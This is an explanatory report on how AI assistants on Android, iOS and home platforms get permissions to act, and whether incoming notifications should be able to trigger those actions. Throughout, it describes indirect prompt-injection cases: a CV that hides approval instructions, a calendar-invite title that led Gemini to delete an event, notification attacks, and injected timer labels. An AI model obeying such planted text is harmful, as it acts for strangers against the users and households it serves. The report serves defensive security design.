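# Permissions for AI assistants that act on phones and in smart homes, and whether notifications may trigger their actions

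## What an assistant's permissions decide, and the three roles a notification can play

An AI assistant is a consumer product in which a language model can act for a user as well as answer questions. On Android phones, Google's assistant Gemini can set alarms, open apps, take photographs, and read and reply to the messages in a user's notifications, according to Google's help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. Home Assistant, an open-source platform for controlling household devices, lets a language model fetch data from those devices and operate them. Each action or data source that the model can call, such as "send message" or "set thermostat", is a tool. An assistant's permissions determine which tools it can use, on whose behalf and under what conditions.

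Permissions are difficult to set mainly because an assistant that reads messages also reads whatever strangers send. For example, a household's assistant might have access to a messaging app, a calendar, the lights, a boiler, a motorised window and the front door lock. While everyone is out, someone messages from an unfamiliar number, claiming to be a courier outside with a parcel and asking to be let in. The sender could be a courier or a burglar, and the assistant receives the same text either way. Whether the door opens depends on permissions that somebody chose before the message arrived.

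### How a request becomes an action

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software parses that text and carries out any actions in the house. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this cycle in OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which run a language model and its tools in a loop. The runtime, meaning the software around the model, waits for an event. It then assembles a system prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, relevant memories and the state of the conversation, and adds the event as the user's prompt. The model generates output. If the output is a tool call (one use of a tool with particular arguments, such as setting the thermostat to 19 degrees), the runtime executes it and appends the result to the list of messages. The model then generates again from the longer list, and the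 loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a maximum number of steps. The work from the starting event to the last tool call is a run, and the starting event is its trigger.

Suppose someone in the household asks, "Has the courier written? Put the delivery in the calendar." The model first outputs a call to the tool that reads messages. The runtime executes that call and adds the courier's text to the list. The model then uses the longer list to output a second call, which creates a calendar event at the time the courier gave. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same division of labour, in which the model returns a tool call and the application runs the code. This division matters for security because other software can refuse a call before the runtime executes it.

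By the time of the calendar entry, the user's words and the courier's words are in the same list. Special markers label the system's instructions, the user's requests and the output of tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the model still processes all of them as one continuous sequence, with no architectural barrier between them. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, including one whose developers had made security a primary goal, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data this way.

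That mixing makes indirect prompt injection possible. An outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's account. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, an attacker only has to place content somewhere the agent will look. On a phone, sending a text message can be enough. Assistants that operate apps by reading the screen face a further problem because they reread it at every step. *Not an A11y* (2026) therefore recommends treating all text from the environment as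 untrusted data unless the user has explicitly authorised it.

Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix. A model has no separate categories for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to its real instructions or by marking outside text as data, but neither method creates a boundary that software can enforce.

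A blanket ban on instructions from outside text would not suit most users either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent that a programmer asks to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which is what the programmer would have wanted. They distinguish a helpful adjustment from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They add that current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

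### Why app permissions leave the matter open

Phones already have a permission system, but its designers built it for apps with a fixed purpose. An app's developer picks from a list of permissions, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. This makes it possible to apply the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), limits the damage when something goes wrong.

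An assistant has no fixed job, so the permissions it needs depend on the request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Under least privilege, the agent can open that issue and write in its comment box, but can access nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the privileges have to change again, when untrusted text from the earlier task may still be in the model's context. Wiping the context first would be secure, but the assistant would lose track of the conversation.

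An app permission is granted to a program and has no place to record whose instructions the program is following. On Android, a single switch turns notification access on or off for the Google app. Once the switch is on, the app has the same access whether the user has asked to hear the latest messages or one of those messages contains a planted instruction to search the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access for authority, requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An assistant is the immediate source of all its tool calls, so the system would also have to identify whose words led to each one.

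Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds some authority and a person without that authority tricks it into using it for them. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it to overwrite the billing records. The compiler had one authority from its owners and another from the user who ran it, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

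The household's assistant is in much the same position. It can unlock the front door because the residents gave it permission. The courier has no such permission, but if the courier's text leads the model to output an "unlock" call, the lock receives a valid command from an authorised program.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the debugging file and would have had none for the billing file. David C argues that the classic problem has this kind of fix but language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on limiting what a confused model can do. These positions seem compatible, because capabilities could still help if ordinary code decides which ones a run receives before the model reads anything risky. They would do little if the model held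 the residents' tokens while reading the courier's message and chose when to use them.

### Four questions for a permission model

An assistant's permission model must therefore specify who may call tools, which tools they may use on which targets, what may start a run, and who approves an action before it takes effect. The table gives one possible set of answers for the household.

| Question | A possible answer | What it means for the courier's message |
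|---|---|---|
| Who may call tools? | The adult residents | The courier's words do not count as a request |
| Which tools, on which targets? | Lights and boiler freely; the door lock for locking only | No "unlock" tool exists for the message to misuse |
| What may start a run? | A resident's request or a set time | The message waits until someone asks about it |
| Who approves? | An adult, on their own phone, before the window opens | A person sees the proposed action first |

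A product can answer one of these questions strictly and leave another unanswered. Home Assistant gives a model access only to devices that the platform's built-in conversation agent can also reach, and does not let it perform administrative tasks. This restricts tools and targets but not what may start a run. Google's lock-screen settings affect who may call tools, because they determine whether Gemini can read and reply to notifications while the phone is locked, when the person speaking may not be its owner. Nous Research's *Home Assistant Integration*, a plug-in for an agent called Hermes, subscribes the agent to live changes in the state of the home and gives it four tools for querying and controlling devices. With such a plug-in, a change in the home can start a run, which a designer would miss by deciding only which devices Hermes may control.

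A strict answer to one of these questions can also make up for a loose answer to another. What starts a run matters much less if the assistant has no tool that unlocks the door. If it has that tool and any message can start a run, approval is nearly the only safeguard against an unwanted unlocking.

### What software can authenticate in a notification

David C relays a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. After reading a courier's message, the household's assistant could do only what the courier could do, so it could not open the door. The rule would also prevent the assistant from unlocking the door for a resident who hears the message and wants to let the courier in. It assumes, too, that the software can tell whose information it is processing,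 and different parts of a notification come from different parties.

The operating system can identify the app that posted a notification, but the app supplies the content. Android delivers notifications to other programs in an object described on Android Developers' reference page *StatusBarNotification*. The object includes the package (the app's unique name) that posted the notification, the numerical user ID under which the notifying app runs, and the time of posting. The system records this time itself, and it can differ from the time given in the notification. Because one app can appoint another to post on its behalf, Android records the posting package and the owning package separately.

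A messaging app that requires users to log in can reasonably link a message to the account that sent it. This does not establish who wrote the message, because someone may have stolen or borrowed the phone, or registered the account an hour ago under the name of a delivery firm. How much information about the sender reaches the assistant depends on what the app puts in the notification.

A notification can contain text that nobody has vouched for, because a trusted friend can forward a paragraph that a stranger wrote, and a calendar app will display an invitation's title just as the organiser typed it. Both are third-party notifications, meaning that their text comes wholly or partly from someone other than the user or the maker of the device. A tenant's message about the boiler is also a third-party notification, but an alert from the boiler's manufacturer about low pressure is not.

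Better identification does not solve the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authenticating a person (verifying who they are) from authorising them (granting them access). If the delivery firm signed its messages cryptographically and the household's software checked the signature, the residents would know that the message came from the firm, but not whether the courier was at the right house. They would also still not have decided to let couriers in.

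### The three roles

A resident may ask to hear the courier's message, the message may influence a later tool call, or it may trigger a run that nobody requested. The wording can be the same in all three cases.

Reading on request is the most familiar of these. Google's help page suggests prompts such as "Do I have any new messages?" and "What messages did I get from Sasha?" If the assistant only reads the courier's message aloud, the door stays shut and the resident decides what to do. The message can still mislead, and Gemini summarises long messages unless the user asks for the full text, so the resident may hear only a summary.

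The message becomes an influence once the assistant can call tools after reading it. Users often want this. When a resident asks the assistant to put a delivery in the calendar, the time has to come from the courier's text, which supplies one argument of a call the resident requested. In an attack, the text determines which tool the model calls. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers wrote instructions into the title of a meeting and invited the victim to it. When the victim asked Gemini to read out the week's events, the title entered the model's context, and Gemini then deleted an event from the calendar.

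In most reported attacks on assistants, a legitimate request from the user brings the hostile text into the run. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes one such attack, which used notifications against Gemini. Christodorescu and colleagues describe others, including an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began when the user asked for a summary of a malicious message. A rule that notifications may never start a run would have stopped none of these attacks, because the user started the run each time. But the scarcity of reported attacks through triggers is weak evidence that triggers are safe, since it may only reflect how few consumer assistants have acted on incoming messages without being asked.

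It is already technically possible for a notification to trigger an assistant's actions. Android Developers' *NotificationListenerService* documents a service that Android calls whenever an app posts a new notification, if the user has granted the listening app access. An assistant built on such a service could start work as soon as the courier's message arrived. Pirch and colleagues list incoming messages, timers and automated calls from other services among the events that start a run in OpenClaw-style agents. When a message arrives, a gateway first checks whether the sender is on an approved list or has paired with the agent.

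Three things change when a message starts the run. First, the sender chooses the moment and can try again as often as they like, whereas an attacker who relies on a user's request has to wait for one. Second, the user may be asleep or at work, and so unlikely to notice an odd action in time to stop it. Third, the tool calls can't be checked against a user's request. When a resident has asked only for the week's events, software can in principle recognise that deleting one goes beyond the task. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the event replaces the user's prompt. If the gateway lets the courier's message through as an event, and the residents have left no rule about deliveries, "please let me in" becomes the assistant's task.

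## How Android and iOS give an assistant access to other apps

A hostile message can make an assistant do only what its tools allow, and on a phone most of those tools belong to other apps. To put a delivery in the calendar, the household's assistant needs the operating system to give it access to the calendar app. The assistant may call a structured function, which is an operation such as "create event" that the app's developer has declared for assistants to use. Otherwise, it may use screen control, in which it reads the app's screen and simulates a person's taps and typing.

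Google announced both app functions and screen control for Android in February 2026. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes functions as offering more control, and screen control as a way to reach apps that have no dedicated integration yet.

### Functions and screen control compared

| | Structured functions | Screen control |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Operations the developer has declared | Nearly anything a person could do in the app |
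| Coverage | Apps whose developers have done the work | Most installed apps, unchanged |
| Record of an action | A named function with arguments | Screenshots, taps and typed text |
| Untrusted text | Whatever the function returns | Everything on each screen the assistant opens |

The difference in scope matters most for actions that a developer doesn't want an assistant to take. The sample notes app in Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* declares functions for listing, creating and editing notes, but none for deleting them. A model misled by an attacker could still overwrite a note with the editing function, but it would need screen control to delete one, by pressing the app's delete button. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the app's developer is in control when an assistant uses functions, while the assistant is in control when it operates the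 screen.

A function call is also easier to check and record, because it has a name and arguments, whereas a tap is hard to interpret without a picture of the screen. The developer utzcoz, who analysed the relevant Android source code in March 2026, found that the system logs each function call and keeps the entry for seven days. The log covers the assistant, the target app, the time and duration, and what started the interaction, but the fields utzcoz lists don't include the function's name or arguments. The residents could learn from this log that their assistant used the calendar app at five past two, but not whether it added a delivery or moved a dentist's appointment.

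The field for what started the interaction can be set to a user's query, a schedule the user set, or "other". A run that began with a notification would presumably count as "other". The assistant supplies the value in its request, so the log contains the assistant's own report rather than something Android observed.

With screen control, a user can open a live view of the screen the assistant is operating and take over, whereas functions run invisibly in the background. This advantage depends on the user watching while the assistant works.

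Functions reduce the amount of untrusted text that reaches the model but don't eliminate it. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, picks the ingredients out of the result and passes them to a function in the shopping app. Anything else in Lisa's email can also reach the model. If the assistant controlled the screen instead, the model might also process the subject lines of other people's emails while looking for Lisa's.

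### How a function call passes through Android

Google calls a declared function an AppFunction. The developer marks the function in the app's code and adds a comment that describes what it does and what each argument means. A Google library then generates a file listing the app's AppFunctions, and Android indexes it. An assistant can search this index for functions that suit a request. If a resident says "remind me to pick up my package at work at five", the model might choose a task app's "create task" function and fill in a title, a time and a place. App developers write the descriptions, so the descriptions are another way an outsider could get text into the model's input.

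The assistant passes its chosen call to Android, which runs a series of checks that utzcoz traced through the code. Android confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be and that any employer's policy on the phone allows the call. It then checks that the caller has permission to use functions and access to this particular app, and that the function is switched on. If every check passes, Android connects to the target app, which runs the function and returns the result. The checks identify the calling program and the target app, but not whose words led to the call, so the assistant can still be a confused deputy.

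The general permission is EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. It has Android's "normal" protection level, which means an app receives it at installation without a dialog. Android restricts access mainly through an allowlist of approved assistants. It builds the list from an entry fixed in its code for a developer tool, an updatable list of assistants, and a setting that developers can change from a connected computer. Each entry in the updatable list pairs an assistant's package name with its signing certificate, so an impostor cannot gain access by copying the name.

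Access to a particular app is separate, and Android stores it for each pair of assistant and target app. The user's explicit choice takes priority over choices from other sources. If the user has made no choice, access depends largely on the target app's developer. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, a developer can set a property indicating that the app supports user control at run time. If the developer sets it to false or does nothing, Android automatically gives the calling assistant "always allow" access at installation.

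So if a developer does nothing, the assistant gets a standing grant, a permission that lasts until the user revokes it. Google says the default maintains compatibility with apps that have not yet adopted the new controls, and it plans to stop honouring the property in a future release. Until then, the residents could install a notes app and an approved assistant could read and edit their notes without any dialog appearing. They can restrict or block this access in the system settings, but they would have to know to look there.

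Google's *AppInteractionManager* documents a newer consent step that comes before an assistant's function calls. It was added in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, which extends the level 37 released with Android 17. The assistant requests a session and names the apps it wants to use. If the session needs the user's approval, Android gives the assistant a consent screen to open, according to Google's *AppInteractionSession.CreateParams.Builder*. Once the session exists, the assistant can attach its function calls to it. New settings screens show every app an assistant can use, every assistant that can use an app, or the access between one assistant and one app.

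Sessions of this kind could carry a session grant, a permission that covers named apps for one run and then expires. The assistant still requests access to whole apps rather than individual functions, so a user who gives it access to the calendar doesn't choose whether it can create events, edit them, or both. The documentation also keeps the older method of calling a function, which doesn't need a session. Anyone judging an assistant therefore needs to know which method it uses, and on which versions of Android.

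Functions are only partly released and need Android 16 or later. In February 2026, McCullough reported that Gemini could fetch pictures from Samsung's Gallery app on the Galaxy S26 and could already use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. As of May 2026, Google described Gemini integration for developers in general as a private preview with trusted testers. Any developer can declare functions and try them with a sample assistant, but only a limited number of apps and assistants have full access.

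### How an assistant operates an app's screen

Android's framework for screen control is Computer Control. Google's *Android Computer Control* sets out how a task proceeds:

1. The assistant requests a session for up to six target apps, which it will use one after another. To do so it must hold a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL.
2. Android shows a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps.
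3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software.
4. The assistant captures the screen, works out the next action, and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It then captures the screen again.
5. When a step needs a person, such as confirming a payment, the assistant hands over control. The user can also ask to take over.

According to Google's guide, only one session can be active at a time. The code that utzcoz examined had a limit of five, so the limit may have changed during development. A designer should plan for one.

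The same code contains several restrictions that would hold even if an attacker misled the model. In strict mode, the assistant can open only the apps that the session names. It can never open the part of Android that displays permission dialogs, so it cannot grant itself more permissions by tapping "Allow". The consent screens filter touches to prevent another app from covering them with its own window and tricking the user into approving what is hidden underneath. If the assistant's program stops, Android closes the session.

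The framework offers much less protection inside a permitted app. Browsing a restaurant's menu and placing an order both consist of taps, and Android cannot distinguish the taps that spend money from those that don't. The assistant's maker is mainly responsible for making that distinction, so Gemini has its own rules in addition to the framework.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a feature called screen automation, for which the user chooses "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". "Always allow" is a standing grant to read and operate other apps' screens, while "Ask every time" is closer to a session grant. If Gemini can do the task through a connected app, meaning a service with its own integration, it uses that instead of screen automation.

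During a task, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. Google says Gemini also "aims to" ask for confirmation before actions such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address. This hedging is appropriate, because Google also says a prompt injection might cause Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages, which are largely the actions that the pauses and confirmations are meant to catch. If a pause depends on the model recognising a sensitive step, text that misleads the model about that step could also prevent the pause.

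Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. But the main attraction of screen automation is that it works in the background, even after the user closes the chat. A resident who asks Gemini to order groceries and then takes a bath is using the feature as intended but not monitoring it.

The feature is in beta, in English, for adults in the United States and South Korea. It is available on the Galaxy S26 series in both countries, and on the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Pixel 10 Pro XL only in the United States. It works with selected apps for ordering food, groceries and rides. Google still labels the underlying Computer Control interface "upcoming" in its overview for developers.

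### How Apple weighs each action

Apple's counterpart to the AppFunction is the App Intent, an action that an app makes available to Siri and other parts of the system. A developer can write a custom intent or adopt a schema, which is Apple's standard definition of a common action such as deleting photos or setting a timer. An intent that adopts a schema becomes a tool for Siri's model. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session from its June developer conference, explains how the schema also determines much of the intent's security.

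Each schema has internal data about the action's possible side effects, which the intent inherits automatically. Deleting photos destroys data, for example, and other intents might leak information or alter shared content. When the model picks an intent, a separate risk evaluation combines the schema's data with the system's current state before the app runs the intent. If the risk is high, the user has to confirm the action, and if the user declines, the app never receives the call.

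Apple uses a seemingly harmless kitchen timer to show why the state of the system matters when deciding whether to ask the user for confirmation. The timer's schema has an optional text label, which the model fills in. A planted instruction could lead the model to create a timer whose label contains further instructions. When the user later asks which timers are running, the label enters the model's context and brings the attacker's text into a new conversation. Apple's system decides case by case whether to ask, because confirming every timer would be excessive and never asking would leave this path open.

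Android's consent dialogs control whether an assistant may use an app, while Apple's confirmation applies to one action at one moment. In principle, Apple's system could allow a resident's own calendar entry without confirmation but require confirmation for the same entry after the assistant has read a stranger's message. Its behavior is hard to predict because Apple does not give developers a list of the conditions that raise the risk. A developer who wants a confirmation every time cannot assume that the system will provide one.

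Authentication is more predictable. An intent's authentication policy determines whether the user must unlock the device before the intent runs. Developers choose the policy for custom intents. Intents that use Apple's schemas have a default policy, which Apple sets according to the sensitivity of the action and its data. Developers can only make that default stricter. For example, if deleting photos requires authentication by default and a developer tries to remove the requirement, the app will not build, and the error message lists the weakest policy Apple permits. A careless iOS developer who uses a schema therefore still gets Apple's default or a stricter policy, whereas an Android developer who ignores the new property leaves the assistant with "always allow".

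Apple has been less clear about records. In the developer forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether Apple supports an audit trail for what Siri AI does on a user's behalf. An Apple engineer replied that the question-and-answer session covered a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums.

### Notifications and locked phones

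An Android assistant with notification access receives notifications through the system's listener service. Since Android 15 (2024), the system has hidden one-time sign-in codes from most apps that use this service. Some trusted apps are exempt, including companion apps for watches, so the maker of a preinstalled assistant should check whether its assistant is exempt too.

Redaction limits what a misled assistant could leak, but it does not make notifications safe to read. When Android detects a code, it replaces the notification's whole text with a placeholder. It passes on all other notifications unchanged, so an instruction in an ordinary message from the courier would reach the assistant intact. Redaction also applies only to notifications. An assistant that opens the messaging app through screen control, or calls a function that returns recent messages, may see the same code in full.

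Apple does not let an ordinary iPhone app subscribe to all other apps' notifications, but Siri is part of the system and can read incoming messages aloud. An attacker can also reach Siri's model without a notification. In its developer session, Apple classes calendar entries and posts from friends as untrusted, because anyone can send an invitation and a "friend" can post anything.

Lock-screen rules guard against a different attacker, someone holding the phone. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini can read and reply to messages in notifications, set alarms, create reminders and control most smart devices, including a thermostat, while the phone is locked. The user must turn on a separate setting for calls and text messages, and must unlock the phone for Gemini to read the calendar. A visitor who picks up a resident's phone might therefore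 be able to hear the courier's message and turn up the heating, but not check the calendar to find out when the residents will be away.

These rules keep personal information from whoever is holding the phone, but they do less to protect against the text that a request brings in. When someone asks a locked phone for new messages, text written by a stranger can enter the model's context while the assistant can still control the thermostat. Requiring the phone to be unlocked would not help much, because a prompt injection works the same way when the owner makes the request.

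A lock can still stop some unattended actions. According to utzcoz, Android does not start a Computer Control session on a locked phone, so a message that arrives while the phone is locked could not by itself open a shopping app on the virtual display. The checks that utzcoz describes for function calls do not include whether the phone is locked. On an iPhone, an intent that requires authentication runs only after the owner unlocks the device. If a designer allows notifications to start runs, it would make sense to require an unlocked device for any tool that could cause harm.

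### Who may become an assistant

A user can install a rival assistant on an Android phone but cannot give it as much access to other apps as Gemini has. The allowlist limits which assistants can call apps' functions, and Computer Control accepts only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded. Siri has the equivalent advantage on the iPhone. These restrictions have a security rationale, and they also protect Google and Apple from competitors.

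The security argument for vetting assistants is that one with full access can read someone's mail, see their screen and act in their name, and a fraudulent one could abuse all of this without any injected message. A consent dialog is weak protection against a program designed to obtain consent. Vetting happens before the user sees the dialog, and a signing certificate ties the approval to a known developer. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made a version of this argument in July 2026. He said that phone makers vet assistants today and that opening Android to rivals would remove this safeguard. Apple (2026) had objected to an earlier draft of the same plan, warning of privacy and security risks that included accidental audio capture by voice-activated assistants.

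However, vetting an assistant does not make the messages it reads safe. SafeBreach used the text of notifications to take control of the Android tools of Gemini, Google's own preinstalled assistant. Google fixed that weakness on its servers in November 2025. The incident supports Google's view that access to notifications is dangerous, but it weakens the idea that limiting access to trusted companies solves the problem.

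The competition argument for opening Android to rival assistants is that assistants are becoming a main way of using a phone, and rivals can't compete with Gemini without the access it has. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* notes that about 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. It found that many of the features an assistant needs, such as taking actions in other apps, were almost exclusively available to Gemini. Bologa (2026) adds a privacy argument in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, pointing out that a rival might process data on the phone or collect less of it, but that nobody would switch to it unless it had access to the same calendar and tools.

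On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rivals. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that obliges the largest platforms to let other companies' services work with theirs on equal terms. Google may require certification for five of the features:

- structured functions
- screen control
- integration with system settings and notifications
- central access to the data that apps store on the phone
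- the machinery behind proactive suggestions

The last of these lets an incoming message trigger an assistant. In the Commission's example, a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the assistant displays the flight number from the user's email as a suggested reply. The user decides whether to send it.

Google cannot require certification for the other six features, which include continuous access to the microphone, the camera and the contents of the screen. The user still has to consent. An uncertified assistant may therefore read text from strangers that appears on the screen, but it needs a certificate to act in other apps. This is a sensible division for preventing unwanted actions. It protects less against leaks, because a program that can see the screen and use the internet can already send private information away.

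Certification may test four things, according to The Hacker News: whether the assistant checks the user's intent again before sensitive or irreversible actions, limits accidental disclosure of data, meets basic standards of app security, and resists attacks that would override what the user wants. The same conditions apply to Gemini. Google or an independent body it has approved carries out the assessment, and the Commission allows four weeks for it. Google can suspend a certified assistant only on consistent evidence of practices that cause severe and immediate harm. Users can waive certification for a particular assistant on their own phone, which Google says scammers could exploit.

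None of these restrictions was in the Commission's draft of April 2026, and some critics think the final version concedes too much. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that certification makes Google the judge of its own competitors. It also objects that phrases such as "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" give the Commission nothing to measure, and that the five restricted features are the ones a rival most needs. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had held that a platform's owner could not choose who benefits from access. The objection about measurement is strong, because nobody has a reliable way to certify that a model will resist injection. But without a measure, it is also hard to defend opening these features to everyone with no test.

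Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reported that Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026, saying that the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections". Google also asked for a temporary suspension, but Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) says public reports suggest that this request concerns a separate order to share search data. The Android timetable therefore still stood in early December. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. The features are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, except that Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

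MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reported in July that Apple would leave Siri AI, the version of its assistant announced for iOS 27, out of the EU launch because of the same law. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" that would let other companies' assistants safely use Siri's capabilities, and said that regulators rejected all its proposals. The Commission says that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead.

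Bologa suggests making certification more concrete by testing each assistant that asks for access. The assistant would have to rearrange a meeting while testers send it a malicious invitation, try to divert data to an unapproved service and revoke its permission to use the calendar. Independent certifiers and the Commission would see which safeguards failed, and Google's own assistant would face the same tests. Testers could then observe how an assistant responds to text from a stranger, which cannot be determined from a signing certificate or a place on an allowlist.

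## Choosing which home devices an assistant may control

An assistant that passed those tests might still follow a stranger's instruction, so the residents have to decide how much of the house it could then operate. They mostly do this in a home platform, such as Google Home or Apple Home, which connects devices from different manufacturers and relays commands to them.

### How a platform passes devices to a model

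Many smart devices take their commands from the manufacturer's servers. To connect one to Alexa, Amazon's assistant, a resident signs in to their account with the manufacturer and approves a link. According to Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons*, every request Amazon later sends to the manufacturer includes an access token, which gives Amazon access to the resident's devices.

Alexa then needs a list of the devices and what each can do. In Amazon's documented format, a front door lock has the category "smart lock", three possible states (locked, unlocked and jammed) and two commands, Lock and Unlock. Google's platform works similarly. Each command specifies a device and any details, such as a lamp's brightness level.

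Home Assistant says it rebuilds the model's set of tools for every request, so a developer can offer different tools depending on which device the request came from. With some programming, a household could give the hall speaker fewer tools than a resident's phone.

The residents can restrict the assistant by leaving the lock manufacturer's account unlinked, keeping the lock off the device list, or listing the lock but withholding the Unlock command. The last option keeps the assistant most useful, because it can still lock the door at night.

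### Access by home, device or command

The four main platforms divide access differently.

| Platform | What the basic grant covers | Finer control |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home with Gemini | Every home and device the user's account can control, including later additions | Google withholds some commands |
| Alexa+ | Devices from each manufacturer's account that the user links | The user enables unlocking for each lock |
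| Apple Home with Siri | Accessories set up in the Home app | Some commands need an unlocked phone, tablet or computer |
| Home Assistant | Individual devices and readings that the household selects | A script can offer one fixed action |

Gemini gets the broadest access. According to Google, a user who connects Google Home to the Gemini mobile app lets Gemini control all the homes and devices their own account can control, including any added or shared later. If a resident connects Gemini when the house has only smart lights, Gemini can control a smart heater installed six months later without new permission.

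Google is stricter with other companies' apps. Under Google's *Permissions API*, the user chooses a home and then which device types to share, from those Google has approved for the app. For sensitive types, the user can choose individual devices, so someone with three locks can share just one. Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* adds that an app must complete certification before it can request sensitive devices. Google reasons that a holiday rental app has a use for locks but a film streaming app does not. The same dialogs could let a resident give Gemini access to only the lights, which would suit a program that reads messages from strangers.

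Home Assistant calls each controllable function or reading, such as a lamp or a temperature sensor, an entity. The household chooses which entities to expose to the assistant, one by one, in a settings tab. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* says this prevents people from accidentally controlling locks and garage doors by voice. *Best practices with Assist* describes every entity as opt-in and recommends exposing as few as possible, though mainly for speed and cost. However, in the forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, a user reports having more than 300 entities exposed by default, so residents should check the list themselves.

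Home Assistant users can let an assistant carry out a single command by exposing a script, which is a fixed sequence of actions. The platform turns scripts into tools that the model can call directly, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*. The residents could expose a script that locks the front door without exposing the lock itself. The model would then have no tool for unlocking the door.

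Developers can also label a Home Assistant tool as read-only or destructive. If they add no labels, the platform describes the tool to the model as one that changes things, can destroy them and reaches outside the home. This default is cautious, but the labels only help the model decide when to call a tool and don't block any calls.

Narrow access limits what an assistant can do, so developers may be tempted to work around it. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) rejected Home Assistant's built-in interface for models because its scope was "very limited", and instead connected its agent to a broader programming interface through handwritten tools. It also left every critical device out of the test home to reduce the risk. A household that uses the broader connection should also exclude critical devices.

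Amazon's *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home* reports that in July 2026 the company released a preview of a developer toolkit for Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on language models. Developers can use it to create custom device capabilities by chatting with an Alexa+ agent or uploading a specification. A custom command may not fit any existing risk category, so somebody has to rate its risk before an assistant can use it.

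### Which actions the platforms guard

All four platforms treat unlocking a door as special, but they guard it in different ways.

Google has long required a PIN for certain voice commands. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, written for the older Google Assistant, describes the exchange:

1. A resident asks the assistant to unlock the door.
2. Google sends the command to the lock manufacturer's service.
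3. The service rejects it and asks for a PIN.
4. The assistant asks the resident for the code.
5. Google sends the command again with the code, and the service checks it before unlocking the door.

Manufacturers must support this exchange to have their products certified. It is required for unlocking, disarming an alarm, and switching a camera on or off. It is also required for opening and closing doors, garage doors, gates and windows, and for restarting or reconfiguring a router. For locking a door or arming an alarm, Google suggests a simple yes or no.

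The manufacturer's software checks the PIN, so requiring one could stop a misled model that doesn't have it. A designer should keep the PIN out of the model's context, or a later message might lead the model to reuse it.

The Gemini mobile app does not support this exchange and cannot complete any security device action that needs a PIN. For unsupported actions, it opens the Google Home app or links to it, and the resident then operates the device directly. This adds a few seconds, but it means the model cannot unlock the door.

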